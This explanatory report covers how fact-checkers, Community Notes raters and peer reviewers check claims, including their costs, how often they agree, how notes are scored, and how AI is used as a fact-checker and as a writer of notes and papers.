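Staff numbers and output suggest that one check takes roughly a few person-days. PolitiFact published 10,710 checks between January 2016 and August 2022, or about 1,600 a year. It listed 14 full-time staff in an application to the International Fact-Checking Network, which implies about two working days per check, not counting the work of interns, freelancers and partner newsrooms. Full Fact published 625 checks in 2021, and an assessor for the network counted 38 employees the following year. That would be about 13 days per check if they all worked only on checks, but many do other jobs, such as policy work and fundraising.

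Fact-checkers cover few claims where few people are paid to do the work. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found 50 local American projects, which together published 976 checks between January 2022 and that November's elections, or about two a month each. Thousands of politicians' claims went unchecked.

Money is the main constraint. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) surveyed 141 signatories in 71 countries about 2025. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and more than a third had cut staff. Financially, 67.2% described themselves as vulnerable and another 8.8% as in crisis.

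Much of fact-checkers' funding has come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which pays them to assess posts on its platforms. Meta supplied 34.3% of the average organization's revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. It ended the programme in the United States in 2025. In September 2026 it announced tests in sixteen Latin American countries of Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced its American fact-checkers. Meta suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). Meta's Oversight Board asked it not to drop fact-checkers in favour of the notes (Geo News, 2026, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

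Fact-checking organizations that lose a platform's funding may have to close or change their work. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center had relied mainly on Meta for funding. In Francisco (2026), *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, described how it now works with government bodies and companies, including the police on scams, while trying to protect its independence. This is a delicate position because the center may also need to check the government's claims.

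Fact-checkers are encountering more AI material. Full Fact suspected that AI was involved in the material it examined for four of the checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025).

### Whether fact-checkers agree

Researchers have no answer key for political claims, so they usually test fact-checkers against one another. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared 1,178 PolitiFact checks with 325 by the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, all on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Both outlets had checked only about one in ten of the statements. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range. Lim's 2017 draft, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers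 check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a more encouraging conclusion with far more data. They used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact, and 69.6% of those had received the same rating. The researchers read the other 228 pairs by hand, and found one real contradiction among all 749. In 98 cases the sites' rating scales differed, since Snopes also uses labels such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned". In 59 cases, including the congressional pay rise, the sites had focused on different parts of the claim. Another 57 pairs weren't really the same claim. For instance, Snopes had confirmed that five people died during the Capitol riot,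 while PolitiFact had examined a claim that only one did.

Whether 69.6% or nearly 100% is the more useful figure depends on what a reader needs. Two careful checkers rarely reach opposite conclusions about the facts, but they often attach different labels, and most people see only the label. Poynter (2017), discussing Lim's draft, conceded that assigning a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one. Checkers who agree can also both be wrong, because they often consult the same records and experts.

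The overlap is small mainly because there are so many claims to check. If Snopes and PolitiFact had each drawn at random from one pool of claims, 749 matches would imply a pool of about 166,000 (11,639 × 10,710 / 749), of which the two sites together had checked 13%. Their choices weren't random, however. Both sites go after viral claims, which increases the overlap and would make this estimate too low, but PolitiFact concentrates on politics and Snopes on rumours, which reduces the overlap and would make it too high. The overlap is larger when two outlets pursue the same target. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the *Post*, which was trying to catalogue all of Donald Trump's false and misleading statements, had covered 77.4% of those that PolitiFact checked.

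### Whether readers believe them

A fact check is of little use unless it changes what people believe. In experiments with more than 14,000 Americans in 2023, warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by roughly 25%. The evidence is less settled on how long such effects last. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues followed people in the United States, Britain and Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the improvement in beliefs faded between survey rounds, even among people who had seen checks repeatedly.

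Participants in fact-checking experiments all see the check, but most people who see a rumour never see the article that debunks it. Corrections also tend to work less well after a long delay, which is a problem for professional fact-checking because it takes days.

### One check for many copies

Fact-checkers can cover more claims by reusing a finished check whenever the same claim reappears, a practice they call claim matching. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares a new post with all the finished checks, and a person or a language model decides whether the closest one concerns the same claim. According to News Machines (2025), Full Fact's tool found several MPs repeating one misleading claim about migrant numbers, and staff could ask each for a correction without researching the claim again.

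Reusing one check for many posts can save a great deal of time. If a check takes 16 hours and matches 1,000 posts, the work averages about one minute per post. If a language model wrote those posts in 50 versions that differed in substance, such as in a number, town or date, and every version needed its own full check, the average would rise to 48 minutes per post. The increase would be smaller in practice because the checks would share much of their research.

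Rewording a claim is probably a weak way to avoid a match with an earlier verdict, since current language models are good at recognizing paraphrases. Changing the details is more effective, because the old verdict may no longer apply. The Capitol riot claims, for example, sound alike but need different answers. A strict matching rule misses altered copies, while a loose one attaches verdicts to claims that nobody has checked. Full Fact's developers told News Machines that deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is "quite hard even for humans".

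Matching a claim to an existing fact check can still leave a reader confused. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024), an evaluation of Google's search engine for fact checks, notes that one outlet may rate a claim "Misleading" while another rates it "Mostly True". Matching also doesn't work for new claims, because they have no finished fact check yet.

### AI systems as fact-checkers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to assign PolitiFact's six ratings to about 6,000 claims that the site had already judged. Scores are macro F1, which averages accuracy over the six ratings and runs from 0 to 1. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and models with a reasoning mode did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's models,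 which rarely cited anything.

When the team supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the right article and copy its rating. Even without the summaries, OpenAI's two search models linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that software can match claims to existing fact-checks than that it can check claims itself. The software searched more than 24,000 summaries and placed the right one in its top three suggestions 96% of the time. But it searched with PolitiFact's own wording of the claim, which is easier than starting from a reworded post.

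Many people already use AI to check facts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to two chatbots, xAI's Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. That is about 18 times the number of fact checks that professionals publish in a year, though some of the requests were jokes. Grok's median reply time is 59 seconds, according to *Fact-check?* (2026).

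On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The humans agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so the chatbots trailed them by 9.5 and 6.3 percentage points. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did not differ significantly from the humans. Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested in both studies, so accuracy is probably higher today.

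Breaking news is a harder test because nobody has yet published the answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's trouble checking claims during a war when people were posting AI-generated footage of strikes that never happened. In the 2026 conflict, the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh published 92 checks and reports in 40 days. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh and finds that some were accurate and cited its work, while others were inaccurate.

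AI checkers therefore depend partly on the professionals they may displace. Only 2.9% of the organizations in the IFCN survey had an agreement with an AI company, and the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said in June that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business, as Jacobson (2026) reported in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*. If fact-checkers publish fewer checks, chatbots will have fewer to draw on. Full Fact and other fact-checkers also use AI, mainly for research and translation, and 73% of the surveyed organizations expect it to play a supporting role over the next three years.

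A mistaken AI fact check can do harm because people tend to believe it. In Renault and colleagues' experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact checks moved beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in which participants changed their judgement of a headline even when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

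### The charge of partisan selection

Critics, mostly American conservatives, say that fact-checkers unfairly target one side. Mark Zuckerberg called them too politically biased when he ended Meta's American programme. Holan replies that fact-checkers have faced this accusation even when they made every effort to be fair.

The charge of bias is hard to test because the selection of claims can mislead even if every verdict is correct. If two parties each make 200 false statements out of 1,000 checkable ones, and a fact-checker debunks 60 from one party and 30 from the other, the first will look twice as dishonest. Published ratings therefore can't show which party makes more false statements. Different outlets check few of the same claims, which suggests that editors have a lot of discretion. Under the IFCN code, signatories should choose claims by reach and importance and not concentrate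 unduly on one side, but these instructions conflict if one side's false claims spread further.

Some evidence suggests that editors aren't the only cause of the imbalance. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans, and that both chatbots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies using ratings from professional fact-checkers or groups of ordinary people had found the same pattern. The chatbots' verdicts are weak evidence because chatbots learn from professional fact checks and cite them. The ratings by ordinary people are stronger evidence. Users don't choose posts at random either, and they may ask about the accounts that annoy them or have the most followers.

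DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by OpenAI's search models leaned left. Their measure was based on which party's supporters share a site on Twitter, so it describes the site's audience, not the accuracy of its articles. Most of the cited sites had high reliability scores. A fairer test would have people check a random sample of each party's public statements without knowing who had spoken. That would be expensive because each check takes a few days, and checkers could identify the speaker from many of the statements.

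## Fact checks written and rated by platform users

Community Notes, which X began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, leaves fact-checking to volunteers. They write a sentence or two of context for a post they think is misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the note. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta uses a version of the method on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

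### From proposal to published note

Contributors on X must build up a record as raters before they can write notes. They rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X recalculates every note's score about once an hour. When there is enough agreement that a note is helpful, X displays it beneath the post after a short delay. Later ratings can remove it until its status locks, two weeks after it was written. A note without enough agreement keeps the label "Needs More Ratings", and ordinary users don't see it.

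Meta's version differs in some details. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note may have up to 500 characters and must link to a source, and a contributor's ratings start to count after the tenth. Contributors can also vote on whether a note fits a near-identical copy of the post, which is part of the claim matching that Full Fact does with software. A published note doesn't reduce the post's reach. The post's author can't remove the note but can ask other contributors to review it again. On both platforms, raters judge whether the source supports the note, and neither platform requires them to open the link.

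### How the score works

X publishes its scoring code and its ratings. The core of the code predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that μ is the average across all ratings, and that the rater term i_u is higher for people who tend to approve of notes. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale. The software isn't told anyone's politics but infers these positions from who agreed with whom in the past, and the scale usually ends up resembling political orientation. The note term, i_n, captures the approval that neither the rater's tendency to approve nor shared viewpoint explains.

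The software chooses the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the note term (0.15) is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors (0.03), so the software attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note currently needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which ran X's open-source code, gives the same 0.40 minimum and adds that a note with a note term of −0.08 or lower is labeled "not helpful".

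Laprevotte also shows that the penalty works like nine imaginary ratings of zero added to every note:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is their average after subtracting the rater term, the viewpoint product and μ from each one.

Suppose that μ and the rater term add up to 0.2 for everyone, that raters on one side have a viewpoint factor of 0.5 and those on the other −0.5, and that these values stay fixed. Note A receives 30 ratings, all "helpful" and all from one side. Note B receives 20 ratings, all "helpful", ten from each side. Each "helpful" rating is 0.8 above the 0.2 baseline, and the software divides that 0.8 between the note term and the viewpoint product.

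For note B, any nonzero viewpoint factor would improve the prediction for one side and worsen it equally for the other, so the best value is zero. The note term is 0.8 × 20 / 28.97 = 0.55, and the note appears. For note A, the best fit is a viewpoint factor of 0.785, which accounts for 0.392 of each approval and leaves 0.408. The note term is 0.408 × 30 / 38.97 = 0.31, so the note stays hidden even though it has 50% more approvals than note B.

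| Note | Ratings | Viewpoint factor | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 helpful, all from one side | 0.785 | 0.31 | No |
| B | 10 helpful from each side | 0 | 0.55 | Yes |
| C | 20 helpful from one side, 20 not helpful from the other | 0.85 | 0.25 | No |

Note A's note term will level off at about 0.36, however many more approvals it gets from its own side. That limit depends on how far the raters are from the middle. If all 30 had a viewpoint factor of 0.1, the note would pass both tests, so X separately requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

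X no longer relies solely on the 0.40 threshold to decide which notes to show, because in late 2025 it added a second scoring model that lets it publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core model, only 59% of the notes X had shown met both of the core model's conditions, although the rebuilt version reproduced X's scores only moderately well.

### How many notes appear, and how soon

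Human and AI contributors wrote 857,256 notes on X between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, and X showed 91,670 of them (10.7%). At that pace it would show about 114,000 a year, somewhat more than the roughly 91,000 fact checks that professionals tag worldwide. Laprevotte reports that the share on Meta is 6%.

Not every hidden note is a missed correction. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) analysed the 1.5 million notes written up to January 2025 and found that more than a quarter of the English ones were attached to posts that the community had classed as not misleading. But X never shows a note on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, according to earlier research that Laprevotte cites.

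Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its note at 26 hours, and Borenstein and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 15.5 hours. A few very slow notes probably raise these averages. In a field test described below, successful human-written notes took a median of 5.9 hours. Professional fact-checkers are slower. In the 2022 American midterms, their median fact check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

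By January 2025, volunteers had cast 126.9 million ratings and 145,000 notes had helpful status, or about 875 ratings per helpful note. If each rating took ten seconds, that would be about 2.4 hours of volunteers' time per helpful note, not counting the writing. A PolitiFact check takes about two working days. The two figures involve different amounts of checking, because ten seconds is not long enough to read a source.

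### Whether the notes are right, and what they change

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is related to accuracy but not the same. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites the best evidence on accuracy, a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That study predates AI note writers. Vaccines are also unusually well documented, so the figure may not hold for notes on a rumour about something that happened an hour ago.

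Many notes don't check a fact. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, examined how Meta's notes performed in the November 2026 midterms, the first nationwide American vote since the company dropped its professional fact-checkers there. The notes reached politicians' posts, but the amateurs who wrote them used them differently from how professionals used fact checks.

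Notes slow the spread of posts. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme at X, cite one study that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared and another that found 62% less spread on average. The second study also found that a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. However, notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46%, the post's total engagement falls by about 9%. That may explain why a study of the programme's introduction found no effect on overall engagement with misinformation, even though the same researchers had found large effects on individual posts.

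Borenstein and colleagues asked whether notes can replace professional fact-checkers. They sorted the links in 664,000 English notes using lists of fact-checking sites, a search for "fact-check" in web addresses, and GPT-4 for the rest. At least 5% of the notes cited a professional fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. An earlier study had put the overall share at 1.2%, perhaps because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news.

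The paper concludes that successful notes rely "heavily" on professionals, which seems too strong for 7%. But notes on posts that belonged to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory were about twice as likely to cite a fact-checker, and notes on health, science and scams also cited fact-checkers more often. Volunteers can show without help that a photograph is from 2019, but if professional fact-checking shrinks, notes on claims that take days to investigate will probably suffer most.

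### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began to let AI programs propose notes. This arrangement follows *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025), which proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X sends the programs posts that users have requested a note for or replied to with a question like "@grok is this true?"

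To be admitted, a program must pass a test on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the links in them must open, a classifier must flag no more than 2% of the notes as abusive, and a model must predict that enough of the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion. The link test is a weak check that the cited sources exist, and no part of the admission test checks whether they support the notes. Once admitted, a program may submit more notes the better its notes do with raters, up to 500 a day.

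X owns the biggest AI note writer, the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues describe. It predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and two versions of X's Grok model research those posts and draft notes. Other models then reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. For posts with pictures or video, one of these models compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, which is a kind of support check. In June 2026 the system produced about 240,000 drafts. It discarded five in six before any volunteer saw them and submitted about 40,000, of which around 3,600 became helpful notes.

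The system also checks new ratings of its own notes every minute and, after as few as three, deletes a note that seems unlikely to succeed. That month the Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more new notes a day than before it admitted AI writers. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had proposals only from AI writers and 30% had proposals only from humans.

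An outside test had less favorable results, though it used an earlier system. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that X showed 13.1% of an AI writer's notes and 18.0% of human notes. Raters marked 1.1% of the AI's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI's successful notes took longer, with a median of 7.4 hours, and its late start probably reduced the number of ratings it received.

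Because drafts now cost almost nothing, ratings have become the limiting factor (K in the earlier formula). A note generally needs about ten ratings to appear, and 54% of undecided notes get fewer. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test in the core model except the 0.40 threshold. A third had a high enough average rating but too few ratings. Among the older notes in that group, 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

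Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already shown. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, and they are a fairer sample than people who sought it out. They rated the added notes slightly lower than X's own selection, with 85.8% of ratings "helpful" compared with 90.8%.

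X's programme of user-written fact checks was meant to take fact-checking away from the company, but it now depends on X for most of its output. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September. X's engineers reply that their software uses the same public interface as everybody else's and that people still decide what appears. DiResta points out that outsiders must pay for access to Grok and to X's posts, while X's engineers get both free. Raters can reject any note but can only approve notes that someone has drafted, so X's choice of which posts to write notes on now has a large influence on what gets checked.

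### Coordinated rating

Groups can also try to control the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later the note had lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove the subscribers caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and another.

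Simulations suggest that such campaigns can work. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on artificial raters, some of them acting in bad faith, and found that 5 to 20% of raters acting together could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Coordinated raters could also create false agreement. Selvam and colleagues estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold.

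That estimate covers only the core model. X also looks for accounts whose ratings appear coordinated and recalculates scores without the most active raters. After the study, which X staff co-wrote, X added a check that compares a note's ratings with those from contributors it had asked to rate the note. This works because a group targeting a note can't choose which contributors X asks.

A defence against one kind of abuse can make the other easier. In Laprevotte's simulations, the proposed rule cut the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it raised the share that five accounts could push through from 4.0% to 17.7%. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, suggest giving more weight to raters with a better record, since the current model treats all raters equally once it has accounted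 for viewpoint. In March 2026 the Oversight Board warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that AI will make it easier to create and run large networks of fake accounts. AI would then both add to the notes that need rating and make the ratings less trustworthy.

### When the two sides do not agree

During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's changing vote totals as evidence that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk helped spread the accusation. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly covered it. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026).

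Note C in the table shows why. Twenty people on one side approve, twenty on the other object, and the note term is 0.25. The formula uses only the ratings, so a careful correction and a partisan insult with the same ratings would get the same score. Writing a better note helps only if it changes the minds of people on the other side, which may not happen when the claim has become a test of loyalty.

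AI writers may widen this gap. X rewards programs whose notes succeed, and the Community Writer skips posts on which it expects no note to succeed. Both rules save raters' time, but they also steer AI writers away from false claims that divide people. Many state and local government websites also block automated visitors, so DiResta's own note-writing bot often has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish what an election official has already said.

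Opposing sides can also agree to approve a note that is wrong. The Oversight Board observes that X's algorithm measures disagreement along a single dimension, and Meta has given no sign that its own differs. Where ethnicity, religion, language or caste also divides people, two political camps may agree on a misleading note about a minority that neither represents. The Board advised Meta to exercise extreme caution in such countries and to start in places similar to those where it already has data.

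## Peer review

In peer review, two to four specialists read a whole paper, usually before a journal or conference publishes it, and advise an editor on whether the work is sound and important enough to publish. The reviewers, also called referees, are mostly researchers in the same field and normally work unpaid and anonymously.

### From submission to decision

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe how *Organization Science*, the management journal they edit, reviews papers. A managing editor first checks for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then decides whether the paper deserves review and, if so, passes it to a senior editor who knows the topic better. The deputy or senior editor can reject the paper without review, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, and the editor decides.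 A favorable decision at this stage is usually an invitation to revise and resubmit the paper.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review all their submissions at once. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, took four months to review its submissions. Nearly every paper got at least three reviews from people who could not see the authors' names. Authors had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed the paper, and an "area chair" recommended a decision to more senior chairs. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 papers.

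Reviewers judge both a paper's correctness and its significance. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, in which the chairs of a large machine-learning conference explain their new rules, describes correctness as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance as entirely subjective. A low score may therefore mean that the reviewer found a mistake or found the paper uninteresting.

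Reviewers normally work from the manuscript alone and rarely have time to rerun the analysis, inspect the raw data or open every reference. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review, but opening 40 references at five minutes each would take three hours and twenty minutes. So reviewers mostly check whether the conclusions follow from what the manuscript reports, and an author who invents consistent data has a good chance of passing.

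### Whether a second committee agrees

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested the reliability of its peer review by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The 2014 chairs describe their experiment in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and the 2021 chairs describe theirs in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

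| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half the conference programme still depended on which committee reviewed the papers. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no clear change in consistency.

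Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' opinions. They split the variance in scores among the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it (1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After they corrected for leniency, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variance. Seven years later, the scores of the accepted papers had no relation to how often they had been cited. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores had fewer citations. The two chairs concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. An institution that only has to stop unsound claims mainly needs reviewers who can identify poor papers.

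In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS agreed to accept a paper reviewed by two committees if either wanted it, unless somebody had found a "fatal flaw". Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, the chairs rejected four because of such a flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These figures don't include flaws that both committees missed.

Both experiments predate the current volume of submissions, and nobody has repeated them. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) offers a substitute based on five years of ICLR's public ratings. It assumes that each rating equals the submission's quality plus a random error whose variance is v times that of quality. The correlation is then 1/(1 + v) between two reviews of the same submission, and 1/(1 + v/n) between the average ratings of two panels of n reviewers.

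From ICLR 2023 to ICLR 2027, v rose from 2.73 to 4.21, so the correlation between two reviews fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In 2027, the average scores of two three-reviewer panels have a correlation of 0.42. Using six reviewers per panel would double the reviewing work and raise that only to 0.59. In the simulation, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers the first set accepted in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% by chance.

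The trend up to 2025 came from papers becoming harder to tell apart, with fewer clear successes and more papers that reviewers placed near the cutoff. Careless reviewing doesn't explain it, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Most of the drop in 2027 came from the conference adopting a coarser rating scale and reducing the number of reviews per paper from four to about three. These results come from a model of first-round scores, in which "quality" means whatever reviewers agree on.

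### How many errors reviewers find

Agreement is also a weak guide to correctness. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references.

*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) summarises an older test by Peters and Ceci (1982), who took twelve published psychology articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented obscure ones, and resubmitted each to the journal that had published it. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly citing serious methodological flaws. Either the first reviewers had missed real flaws or the second had found flaws that weren't there, perhaps because the obscure affiliations influenced them.

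Planting errors gives a cleaner measure, because the experimenter knows which errors are there. In a trial published in 2008, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, sent its reviewers test papers with nine major errors in each. They found fewer than three on average, a recall of about 30%, and training barely helped. A former editor of the journal, reviewing the wider evidence in 2006, had called peer review largely a lottery and poor at detecting error or fraud. The reviewers in the trial worked alone. Three of them together would have found more errors, but not three times as many, since some errors are easier for everyone to see. The trial is old and covers only medicine, but the newer planted-error studies have tested software instead of people.

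### AI-written papers at one journal

Gartenberg and colleagues give the fullest account of how AI has changed a journal's workload, in a study of *Organization Science*. They used Pangram, the AI detector that Wiki Education uses, to score 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same span two years earlier. Papers with little or no AI writing fell in number, so papers with more of it account for the entire rise.

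| Pangram score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT's launch | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Heavily AI-written papers therefore did badly, although the editors probably didn't know which papers those were. They still took a lot of work to assess. Editors sent 454 of the 1,190 papers scoring above 30% to reviewers and invited 55 revisions, or about eight reviewed papers per invitation. The ratio was under five to one for papers below 30%.

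The journal kept up by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. In the earlier formula, V rose by 42% and the journal raised K to match. A less prestigious journal might not be able to recruit 30 more senior editors.

By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews also showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that those with higher AI scores contained more about theory and less about data. Their measure is crude, since it counts words such as "framework" and "sample", but if it is right, AI-assisted reviewers are paying less attention to the part of a paper where factual errors are most likely. The AI-assisted reviews had no detectable effect on decisions. The researchers think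 editors probably discounted them, which again means more work for editors.

The study covers one journal in one field and reports only aggregate trends, because no detector is reliable on a single text. The researchers scored abstracts and checked a sample of about 230 full manuscripts. Papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had high-scoring full texts, but there were many exceptions. Pangram can't detect AI used for coding or background research. The reported decline in writing quality is based on readability formulas, and several people who commented on the draft doubted that these measure good writing.

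The most important limit is that AI writing may not be the cause of rejection. When the team compared papers by the same author, the link between the two was no longer statistically significant. Authors with weaker papers may use AI more. If so, an editor who treats a high score as evidence about the research would be relying on a correlation that could disappear once stronger authors write the same way.

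A paper rejected by one journal can still be published in another. Of the rejected papers scoring above 70%, 1.9% had already appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those scoring under 15%. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, and most rejected manuscripts were probably still under review elsewhere.

### The conferences

Conferences in AI have grown much faster than *Organization Science*. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. By early November 2026, 40,458 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 had public ratings, up from 18,791 the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate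 that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 had already taken 188 working years, at three hours a review.

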